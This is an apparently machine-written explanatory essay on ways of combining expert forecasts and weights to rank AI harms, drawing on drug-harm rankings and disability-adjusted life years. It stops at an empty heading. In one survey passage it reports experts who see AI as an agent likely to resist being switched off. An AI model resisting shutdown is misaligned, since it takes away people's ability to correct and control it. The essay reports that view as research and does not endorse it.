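We can't yet use past accuracy to choose between rules for combining forecasts of catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. However, many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and any rule that produces low numbers will score well on such questions until a catastrophe occurs. The mean is the natural choice for a budget that aims to reduce expected harm, but a ranking that gives only the mean hides how few forecasters may account for it.

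### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All three rules give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions are about quantities in the experts' field whose true values only the organisers know. For each quantity, the expert gives a median estimate and a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value.

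The method scores each expert on calibration and information. Calibration is how well the true values fit the expert's stated probabilities. Out of 20 true values, about one should fall below the expert's range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. Information is how narrow the ranges are, because a range as wide as zero to a billion is useless even if it contains the true value. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cutoff. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions they want answered.

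Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. It beat equal weighting in all but one when they scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which is a generous test. When they set the weights on some of the questions and scored the method on the rest, its advantage shrank but survived in most studies. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in an earlier, smaller set of studies. On the whole, the evidence favours the method where good test questions exist.

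For AI catastrophes, there are almost no questions with known answers on which to test experts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. An organiser could test a biologist on past laboratory accidents and an AI researcher on benchmark scores, but the tournament found that people's accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to their views of long-term risk. The weights would also depend on the choice of test. Questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured the tournament's experts, while a test across all its subjects would have favoured neither group. Ranking unlike harms adds another difficulty, because a labour economist and a virologist can't sensibly sit the same test.

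Weighting experts by their performance makes more sense when they are estimating the separate facts behind a risk, such as how often phishing emails succeed. There is no basis for weighting their judgments about the severity of unlike harms this way, because there is no correct answer for how many lost jobs equal a death.

### Averaging probability and severity separately

Many organisations ask experts for the likelihood and severity of each risk, average each across the panel, and multiply the averages. The resulting ranking can reverse an order that every expert agrees on. Suppose two experts assess risks X and Y, measuring severity in any unit that can be multiplied by likelihood.

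| | X: probability | X: severity | X: expected harm | Y: probability | Y: severity | Y: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Separate averages | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

Both experts consider Y worse than X, by 1.0 to 0.9. But multiplying the panel's average likelihood by its average severity makes X two and a half times as bad as Y. The ranking reverses because the expert who thinks X is likely also thinks it is mild. Multiplying each expert's likelihood by their severity first, then averaging the results, gives X 0.9 and Y 1.0, which matches both experts' rankings.

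No cleverer pair of averages solves the problem in general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved this in 1979 for groups that choose by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. In outline, they required a method that:

- works for any combination of opinions,
- derives the group's probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities,
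- adopts any probability on which all the members agree,
- prefers one option to another whenever every member does,
- and does not simply copy one member.

No method meets all these conditions. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that dropping the second one does not remove the conflict. He assumed that the members and the group each have preferences that satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, so that each acts on one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. If the members' probabilities and utilities are diverse enough, the group can follow unanimous preferences only by copying one member. Under a stricter version of the unanimity condition, even copying one member is ruled out.

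Multiplying each expert's probability by their severity estimate and then averaging the products gives the panel an average expected harm, but no single probability or severity. This is usually a small loss for a ranking, but it makes the result harder to explain to an official who asks how likely the panel thinks a particular harm is.

A panel can also avoid this problem by letting its members differ only about probabilities. The Delphi study did this by using a fixed severity scale, so its mean severity can't reverse an order of expected scores that all the experts share. But the fixed scale left out the experts' own views of how bad each level is.

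But unanimity is not always worth protecting. The two experts agree that Y is worse than X, but for incompatible reasons, and Mongin himself later called this kind of agreement spurious. Suppose that expert 1 is a security specialist who knows how often attacks succeed, and expert 2 is a doctor who knows how many people they would kill. Then the best estimate for X combines the first expert's probability with the second's severity, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, far above Y. If we don't know whose estimate is better on either point, we could average all four combinations (0.9, 8.1, 0.1 and 0.9). This gives 2.5, the same as multiplying the average probability by the average severity.

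Separate averaging is therefore defensible if severity is a factual quantity, such as a number of deaths, and different experts know about different parts of the risk. It is much harder to defend if severity expresses how much each expert cares about a harm, because then no expert is better informed about severity than any other.

### Breaking a risk into steps

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes this division of knowledge further by splitting a risk into scenarios, and each scenario into quantities that different specialists can estimate. The method is to choose the scenarios and build the models, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators of AI ability such as benchmark scores, estimate how much AI at each level of ability helps an attacker, and combine the results.

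Their main application is cyberattacks, with damage in dollars. The figures below are invented, but the structure is theirs.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of staying undetected | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then doing damage | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
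| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $72 million |

If two experts give totals of $20 million and $200 million, they can use such a table to find the row on which they disagree, and sometimes they can look up the correct value. The model also separates AI's contribution ($52 million here) from attacks that would have happened anyway, a distinction the Delphi question left unclear.

The team fills in the rows using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a modified form of Delphi. Experts first research the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss the differences without pressure to agree, mainly to share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. Every estimate consists of a best guess and a range.

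A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times, which is called a Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution that supports statements such as "a 10 per cent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". Errors multiply too, so if the experts overestimate each of the three chances in the table by a quarter, the estimate of expected damage nearly doubles.

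Murray and colleagues intend the method for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through many effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. This is a serious gap for a ranking across all AI harms, because the ranking would have careful figures for attacks and nothing comparable for lost jobs or loneliness. A reader might assume that attacks are the greater risk because they are better measured.

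### Language models as panellists

Few people know both AI and, say, the economics of ransomware, so Murray and colleagues also try language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. The results of such checks have become more encouraging. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and bots, which are programs built on AI models. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

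The choice of panel members mattered more than the size of the panel. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. This fits the case for giving more weight to forecasters who perform better, on questions that resolve soon enough to show who they are.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found AI forecasters statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own test. But the questions in these tests are about the near future. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won. Estimates for a world with rapid AI progress, or with new safety measures, are also conditional.

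A panel of AI models could still be useful for repeating a Delphi study many times with small changes, for instance listing AI as one category and then as four. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Facts, values and ways of reasoning

Most of the disagreement in the tournament was about facts, at least in form. Whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 is a factual question, and an expert's values should not affect the answer. But the facts in dispute are hard to establish. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a median probability of 90 per cent, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The two groups disagreed about whether such an AI would develop dangerous goals,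 how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Different habits of reasoning lay behind these. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a value judgement, and no single observation would refute either.

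Some of the gap was about timing. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. How much a disaster in the 25th century should count today is a value judgement, and for someone who gives it full weight, the two groups nearly agree.

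Surveys often mix facts and values in a single question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether AI with superhuman scientific ability is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42 per cent agreed. Some of them may expect it late, while others may expect it sooner but care less about distant harms. Field also found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees it as an agent likely to resist. The first group was less familiar with research on AI safety. That may be why they worry less, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the subject. The response rate was also low, at about 10 per cent.

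For some factual questions, a single probability may be the wrong kind of answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's CSET, gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Experts who report both limits show how much they don't know about the probability. If the ranges for two risks overlap, a ranking can leave that pair unordered.

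Experts can also agree on priorities without agreeing on the facts. Participants in the 2022 tournament said how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear weapons first for the $50 billion in the final survey. Some of them probably thought that AI was the smaller danger but had received too little money.

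A panel could separate disagreement about how likely the harms are from disagreement about how much each one matters by asking its members to rank the harms twice, first with their own probabilities and then with a common set supplied by the organisers. If the members agree much more the second time, their dispute is mostly about facts, and more research could help. If they disagree as much as before, they are weighing the harms differently, and averaging their rankings would hide that.

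## Stating the weights openly: the British ranking of drug harms

A panel that has to weigh deaths against lost income can write down how much each counts. Anyone who disagrees can then change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. In *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), British drug experts ranked 20 drugs on 16 weighted criteria, from deaths to family breakdown and economic cost. These harms are almost as varied as those of AI. Alcohol came first, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine.

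Home Secretary Alan Johnson sacked David Nutt as a government adviser in late 2009 for his views on drug harms and drug policy, according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, whose members, with two invited specialists, scored the drugs for the ranking in a one-day workshop. An earlier scale, which Nutt and other colleagues published in 2007, used only raw scores. The new one added weights to try to make it more valid, according to the review *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*.

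### Scores, swings and a sum

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a group scores every option on several criteria, weights each criterion by how much it matters, and adds up the weighted scores. Nine of the 16 criteria in the British ranking cover harm to the person who takes the drug, such as overdose, dependence and the loss of a job or home. The other seven cover harm to other people, including injuries, crime and damage to families.

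On each criterion, the panel gave 100 to the most harmful drug and scored the rest in proportion, with 0 for no harm. A drug that scores 50 does half as much harm on that criterion as the worst one. The worst drug for the environment and the worst drug for injuries both score 100, even though the first may do far less damage, so the panel could not simply add the scores.

Swing weights deal with this. The weight of a criterion depends on how much a move from its best level to its worst matters, compared with the same move on other criteria. The panel sets the weights in four steps:

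1. Take a group of related criteria, such as the four physical harms to users, and ask which swing from 0 to 100 matters most. That swing gets 100 points. In the British ranking it was drug-related mortality, which covers deaths from cancers, road accidents, HIV and suicide.
2. Give the other swings in the group points in proportion. The final British weights imply 80 points for deaths from overdose and about 64 each for direct and indirect damage to health.
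3. Compare the groups with each other in the same way, and finally compare harm to users with harm to others.
4. Rescale all 16 weights so that they add up to 100 per cent and keep their ratios.

The total for each drug is then the sum of weight times score:

overall harm = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₁₆ × s₁₆

Crack scored 80 on crime, for example, and crime had a weight of 10.2 per cent, so crime added about 8.2 points to crack's total.

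A swing weight expresses how much the swing on a criterion matters, not how important the criterion is in general. If the worst drug on the list killed only ten people a year, even a panel that valued life above everything else should give deaths a small weight. Evidence can help establish how large a swing is, but how much it matters is a judgment. The drug panel made that judgment itself, whereas the AI experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had no part in setting the exchange rates in the survey's severity scale.

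### The results and how firmly they hold

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranks first because of the harm it does to people other than the drinker. Harm to others had 54 per cent of the weight and harm to users had 46 per cent. The separate scores for these two kinds of harm imply that crack would overtake alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose to about 69 per cent.

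Van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues (2015), in *European rating of drug harms*, tested a European version of the ranking in more detail. Alcohol fell to fourth place when harm to others had less than a tenth of the weight. It stayed first if any single criterion lost all its weight, but for 11 of the 16 criteria, a large enough increase put heroin, crack or tobacco first. (The article describes these last two results the other way round, which must be a slip. Alcohol led heroin by 17 points and no criterion had more than 11.6 per cent of the weight, so removing one could not have closed the gap.)

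Panels in Australia, the United States and Canada have repeated the exercise with similar criteria. Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, added drugs such as fentanyl. Broman, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, added withdrawal and legal consequences as criteria. Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Drug harms in Canada*, accounted for the number of users on every criterion.

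| Panel | Drugs | Highest totals |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 |
| European Union | 20 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 |
| Australia | 22 | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66, heroin 58 |
| United States | 19 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 |
| Canada | 16 | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, nonprescription opioids 33 |

Each panel's 100 is the worst drug on its own list, so the pattern of the totals can be compared between countries but the totals themselves cannot. The patterns are often similar. The European totals have a correlation of 0.993 with the British ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The American totals correlate at 0.87 with the British, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian and 0.72 with the New Zealand totals.

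### Why the panels agree

The near-perfect match between the British and European results is less impressive than it looks because the two sets of scores were probably not independent. Only 27 of the European panel's 320 scores differed from the British ones, even counting differences of a single point. Many of the matches may be zeros and hundreds, but two groups scoring from scratch would be very unlikely to produce 293 identical numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that nobody briefed the 40 experts on the British scores beforehand. But two of those experts had taken part in the British workshop, and Nutt and Phillips guided the European one, although they did not score.

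The other panels also had people in common. Nutt helped to facilitate the Australian workshop, and Phillips facilitated the American and Canadian ones. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* counts five earlier expert rankings and suggests they were consistent partly because one senior author was involved in all of them. German addiction specialists agreed less closely with the European panel; *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports a rank correlation of 0.73. The Germans considered alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful than the European panel did, and ecstasy and magic mushrooms more harmful.

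Panels can also agree on the totals while disagreeing about values. The British panel gave crime a weight of 10.2 per cent, and the European panel gave it 2.9 per cent. The Europeans also cut crack's score for crime from 80 to 20, so crime contributed about 0.6 points to crack's European total, compared with 8.2 in Britain. The order of the drugs barely changed, because a drug that scores high for harm on one criterion tends to score high on many, so most sets of weights put it near the top. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* also found that applying the European weights made no relevant difference to the order that German experts or drug users gave. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the weights matter little for drugs, but they do little to show that the panels chose the right ones.

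The first six places in the Canadian ranking match a separate estimate of what each drug costs the country in health care, lost productivity and criminal justice, which gives the ranking some outside support. The match tests the scores more than the weights, and the ranking and the estimate are not wholly independent, because economic cost is one of the ranking's criteria.

An organiser could separate validity from shared values by keeping the scores and letting very different groups set the weights. Broman and colleagues suggest asking politicians, police and people who use drugs, since these groups might weigh the harms differently. If the order stayed the same, it would not depend on the outlook of addiction specialists.

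### Harm per user or harm in total

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, made the most thorough case against the British ranking. Their most damaging technical point is that the panel measured harm to users per person but harm to others mainly for the whole country, and then added the two together.

For example, the panel scored tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties, equally on harm to users, at 37 each before weighting. Tobacco's total was 26 and GHB's was 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. If the two drugs are equally harmful per user, tobacco does 170 times as much harm to users overall, yet its total is only about a third higher.

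The mixture also makes the weights hard to interpret. Economic cost has a weight of 12.8 per cent, more than both kinds of death together (11.5). This is less callous than it seems, because the deaths are a risk to a single user while the cost is that of the whole country.

Later panels have largely accepted this criticism. Bonomo and colleagues recalculated their Australian ranking with the number of users included in harm to users. Cannabis rose from 13th place to fourth, cigarettes rose from fifth to second, and fentanyls, which few Australians used, dropped from fourth to 17th. Crépault and colleagues, including Nutt and Phillips, counted users on every criterion from the start. Accounts of what earlier panels did still differ. Phillips told the American panel that earlier experts had considered both the harm to each person and the number of people, but Bonomo and colleagues write that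 their main analysis of harm to users did not include the number of users.

Anyone ranking AI harms also has to choose between harm per user and total harm. A companion chatbot that slightly harms each of 100 million users could rank far below a product that severely harms its few users on the first measure, and far above it on the second. Total harm is the relevant figure for a government dividing a national budget.

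### Harms that depend on the law and on each other

Some of the harms on the list depend on the law rather than on a drug's chemistry. Caulkins and colleagues point out that the pollution from small, crude methamphetamine laboratories would disappear if the drug were legal. Prison costs and much drug-related crime also depend on the law. They write, "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." The useful comparison is between cocaine under a ban and cocaine without one, but a ranking made under current law covers only cocaine under a ban.

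So alcohol could be the most harmful drug, and banning it could still do more harm than good. Broman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between their ranking and the strictness of American drug law, and took this to support the view that the law is out of line with expert knowledge. Caulkins and colleagues had argued 15 years earlier that such a mismatch is not in itself evidence of bad policy. AI harms also depend on policy. The damage from lost jobs varies with unemployment benefits and retraining, so a government cannot tell from a high rank for job loss which measure would reduce the damage.

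Drugs also affect one another. On the British totals, banning every drug that scores above a threshold set anywhere between 27 and 54 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack. The panel also scored each drug as if people took it alone, but people who take mephedrone, a stimulant, often drink as well.

The formula itself has a related problem, because adding weighted scores is valid only if the criteria are "mutually preferentially independent", which roughly means that trade-offs between some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. Caulkins and colleagues give drug dependence as a counterexample. People crave water but it does no damage, and arsenic is deadly but has no appeal, so neither is much of a social problem. With equal weights on craving and damage, water (100 and 0) and arsenic (0 and 100) both total 50, the same as a drug that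 scores 50 on each, although only that drug is likely to do widespread harm. Multiplying the two scores would separate the drug from the other two. More complicated formulas can handle such cases, but panels find it harder to supply the numbers for them.

### One number or a table

Caulkins and colleagues' deeper objection is that research cannot produce the weights. The panel made a value judgment when it counted overdose deaths as 80 per cent as important as other drug-related deaths, and the public has no reason to assume that scientists share its values. The panel also left out benefits, although alcohol is legal partly because people enjoy it. In *The concept of 'drug harms'*, Peter Cohen goes further, arguing that experts cannot validly rank drug harms without a quantified definition of harm, though he welcomes Nutt's challenge to the rankings the law implies.

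Caulkins and colleagues propose a harm matrix instead of a ranking. Each row is a drug under a particular policy, each column is a kind of harm, and nobody combines the columns into a single score. A minister would learn that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while tobacco kills far more people, slowly, through cancer and heart disease.

Nutt called his reply "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". He conceded that his 2007 model was imperfect but considered it "good enough to be useful". His best argument was that governments already reduce each drug to a single point when they assign it to a legal class, so politicians are used to such judgments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues later added that including benefits, legal status and interactions would improve the analysis but would be very hard. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public struggles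 with several dimensions, experts should help it to understand them. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, were less concerned about the flaws and argued that even these limited scales would be much better than policies that ignored the evidence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because every multi-criteria ranking contains a harm matrix, the table of scores before weighting. A panel can publish that table and let readers apply their own weights, but it can't present the total as a scientific finding independent of the weights.

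### Three AI harms and two sets of weights

Weights matter much more when each option is worst on a different criterion, as tends to happen with AI harms. The three harms in this invented example cover the same ten years. Chatbots leave 20 million people with mild but lasting anxiety. Automation puts two million people out of work for a year, costing them $35,000 each, or $70 billion in total. There is also a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills ten million people, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths. A panel scores the expected harm from each on three criteria.

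| Harm | Deaths | Lost income | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological damage | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Job loss | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Mass death | 100 | 10 | 5 |

One official gives 60 per cent of the weight to deaths and 20 per cent each to lost income and distress. Another gives 60 per cent to distress and 20 per cent each to deaths and lost income.

| Harm | Total with most weight on deaths | Total with most weight on distress |
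|---|---|---|
| Psychological damage | 27 | 65 |
| Job loss | 34 | 46 |
| Mass death | 63 | 25 |

The order reverses completely. Both sets of weights are defensible. The first official treats one death as equal to $21 million of lost income, or to the anxiety of 6,000 people. The second treats one death as equal to $7 million of lost income, or to the anxiety of about 670 people. Both dollar figures fall within the range the US health department uses for the value of a statistical life.

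The officials accept the same scores and give lost income the same weight, so they can see that they disagree only about how to weight deaths and distress. If lost income keeps its 20 per cent, mass death ranks first when deaths have more than about 41 per cent of the total weight, and psychological damage ranks first when they have less. A panel would tell readers more by publishing this threshold than by publishing either list.

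No ranking of AI harms published by late 2026 seems to use swing weights. *AI Harmonics* (2025) comes fairly close. It ranks categories of harm in reported AI incidents, using an order of nine affected groups from least to most severely affected. Artists are at the bottom, workers are in the middle, and vulnerable groups, the public sector and the general public are at the top. The method uses only this order, so changing the top group's severity from 9 to 10 makes no difference. This avoids stating exchange rates, but placing the public sector above vulnerable groups is still a value judgment. The framework's sensitivity tests include alternative orders for that reason.

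*Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) assesses the risks of generative AI with grey DEMATEL, a multi-criteria technique in which experts judge how strongly each factor influences the others. Such a technique can identify risks that drive many others, but how much a risk influences others is not the same as how much harm it does.

### When the worst level has no limit

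Swing weighting requires a worst level for every criterion. In the example, the worst level for deaths was 10,000 expected deaths, the highest figure on the list. If the panel raises that level to eight billion to make room for human extinction, the pandemic's score for deaths falls from 100 to 0.000125. If the first official keeps the weights of 60, 20 and 20, the pandemic's total drops from 63 to 3 and it ranks last, even though the official's view of the pandemic has not changed.

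To preserve the original judgment, the official would have to make the weight on deaths 800,000 times larger relative to the others, at 48 million against 20 for each of the other two. If the weights were rescaled to total 100 per cent, deaths would have more than 99.9999 per cent. The three harms would keep their order, but it is hard to believe that anyone could tell by reflection whether extinction matters 2.4 million times as much as the anxiety of 20 million people or only 240,000 times as much. With the second ratio, the pandemic would fall from first place to last.

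Eight billion may not be the limit either, because anyone who also counts the future people who would never be born has no agreed figure for the worst case. As the top of the scale rises, the scores shrink, and the weight has to rise in proportion to compensate. If the scale has no top, the panel has no swing to judge and cannot set a weight.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad does not solve the problem. The extinction criterion would take all the weight and leave none for lost income or distress, so the panel could not compare harms that carry no risk of extinction. The formula also could not rank a one-in-ten chance of extinction above a one-in-a-billion chance, because both would have infinite expected harm.

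A panel could instead cap the scale, say at ten million deaths, which would make the weights manageable again. Extinction would then count the same as a disaster that killed ten million people, even though it would kill 800 times as many. A panel that finds this unacceptable can leave extinction out of the weighted sum and report its probability next to the ranking.

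## Converting deaths, mental illness and lost jobs into one unit

The two officials in the last example disagreed about how much anxiety is as bad as one death, and neither had evidence for their figure. Health researchers have put similar questions to the public. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) compares the health people lose to different diseases and injuries worldwide, putting depression, deafness, back pain and death on one scale. It is the largest attempt of its kind, and researchers could use its unit to compare psychological damage from AI with deaths. Lost jobs fit the unit badly, though a 2025 framework for AI risk sets them beside deaths and dollar amounts.

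### How a condition gets a number

A disability weight is a number from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss of health equivalent to death. A small group of health professionals chose the GBD's weights in the 1990s. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced these with weights based on the answers of about 30,000 people, from household surveys in five countries and an open web survey. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added answers from 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

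In most of the survey, respondents read short, plain descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and chose the healthier one, without giving any numbers. Most respondents did this 15 times, with pairs that a computer picked at random.

The researchers used a probit model to turn these choices into distances between conditions, based on how much respondents disagreed. The model places two conditions far apart if nearly everyone picks the same person as healthier, and treats them as about equally bad if respondents split evenly.

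share who call A healthier = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts a gap in severity into a share of respondents. Gaps of 0, 1 and 2 give 50, 84 and 98 per cent. Each condition appears in many pairs, so the model can place all the conditions on one line.

That line shows how far apart the conditions are, but not where full health and death fall on it. To place those two points, the researchers asked some people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 4,000 cases of a lifelong illness, their answer implies a weight of 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25, for that illness. The researchers collected such answers for 30 conditions and used them to convert every position on the line into a weight.

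| Condition | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anxiety | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 |
| Moderate anxiety | 0.133 | 0.091–0.186 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124–0.260 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |

A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is the loss of one year of full health. The total for any cause of harm adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with the weight as a discount:

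DALYs = deaths × years lost per death + cases × disability weight × years per case

A death that shortens someone's life by 40 years adds 40 DALYs, almost exactly as many as a hundred people having moderate depression for a year.

### How far to trust the weights

A ranking that compares depression with mass death depends heavily on survey questions about life-saving programmes, and the evidence from those questions is limited. Only one of the four versions of the original web survey included them. The researchers recruited participants for that survey partly through journals, scientific meetings and their own professional networks, and 93 per cent had higher education. The European survey repeated the questions, but Salomon and colleagues left out the answers because a separate analysis suggested that they were not valid. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* also used the GBD's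 link to death, noting that web surveys of the general public give poor data on this point. The comparison between illness and death therefore relies on a much smaller and unusually educated group, whereas about 60,000 people helped determine how illnesses compare with each other.

The weights also depend on how the researchers describe a condition. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the 2012 results, but the weight rose to 0.215 after the researchers added to the description that the person has trouble communicating and relating to other people. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The wording would also affect a weight for dependence on a chatbot. A description that mentions only long hours of use would probably get a far lower weight than one that adds withdrawal from friends.

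Duration affected people's answers much less. They were nearly the same whether the conditions lasted a week or a lifetime, with a correlation of 0.981. This supports using one weight for short and long episodes. It does not show that a month of depression is a twelfth as bad as a year of it, because both conditions in a pair always lasted equally long.

The weights agree fairly well between countries. In the 2012 study, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh (0.75). Individual weights can still differ widely when the overall correlation is high. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that 55 of 226 Japanese weights differed from the GBD's by more than a factor of two.

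### Adaptation, discrimination and harms that are not illnesses

People who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than other people imagine. Salomon and colleagues suggest that patients who have adapted may underestimate the health they have lost, and that they know their own condition much better than the ones they would compare it with. They surveyed the general public instead, partly because public policy in a democracy should reflect the public's views. This is reasonable, but it isn't obvious that a hearing respondent judges the loss more accurately than a deaf person who has built a good life.

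Another old objection is that the unit discriminates against disabled people. The panel that set the weights in the 1990s had to choose between prolonging the lives of healthy people and prolonging the lives of disabled people. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord, in *The value of DALY life* (1999), objected that this question presupposes that disabled people's lives are worth less. The newer surveys dropped it and instead ask who is healthier, and some versions also ask how much good different health programmes do. The GBD also counts the years lost to a death in full, whatever the person's health was. This answers the objection when the unit is used only to measure harm. A health service that used the same weights to decide whom to treat could still discriminate, because it would gain fewer healthy years by saving someone with a lasting disability.

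The unit covers only health, which is its most serious limitation for AI harms. Fraud, censorship, discrimination and job loss count only to the extent that they make people ill or kill them. Salomon and colleagues limited the unit to health deliberately, because many constitutions and treaties give health a special status and because they expected judgments about health to vary less between societies than judgments about welfare. For example, a disability does more damage to a person's life in a country without disability insurance, but the loss of health is the same.

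### Depression among users against a small chance of mass death

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the disability weight. One billion people use AI systems, and 0.1 per cent of them suffer an extra month of moderate depression each year as a result. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that AI causes the deaths of a million people, each of whom loses 40 years of life.

| Harm | Calculation | Life years lost per year |
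|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 million people × 0.396 × 1/12 | 33,000 |
| Mass death | 1% × 1 million deaths × 40 | 400,000 |

Mass death is about 12 times as bad as depression if 0.1 per cent of users become depressed. If 2 per cent did, the loss from depression would be 660,000 life years, and depression would be the worse harm. The two harms are equal at about 1.2 per cent.

Across the disability weight's uncertainty interval, this threshold ranges only from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent of users. The chance of mass death affects it much more. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, depression becomes the larger harm once 0.12 per cent of users are affected. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times that of the superforecasters. An official with a limited research budget would therefore learn more from better estimates of how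 often each harm occurs than from a better disability weight.

Mild harms can also make up most of the total if they last. In the officials' example, chatbots left 20 million people with mild anxiety for ten years. At the GBD's weight of 0.030, this equals six million lost life years, 15 times the loss from the pandemic's 10,000 expected deaths at 40 years each. One death would equal ten years of mild anxiety for about 130 people. The officials had put that number at 670 and 6,000. The public's answers, taken at face value, would therefore rank psychological damage first by a wide margin.

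There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, it multiplies a very small weight by a very large number of people, and the small weights have been the least stable. When Salomon and colleagues replaced the old weights in 2012, many of those below 0.2 fell significantly. Second, anyone who thinks that enough deaths outrank any amount of mild distress will reject adding the two together, however accurate the weights are.

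### How common psychological harm from AI is

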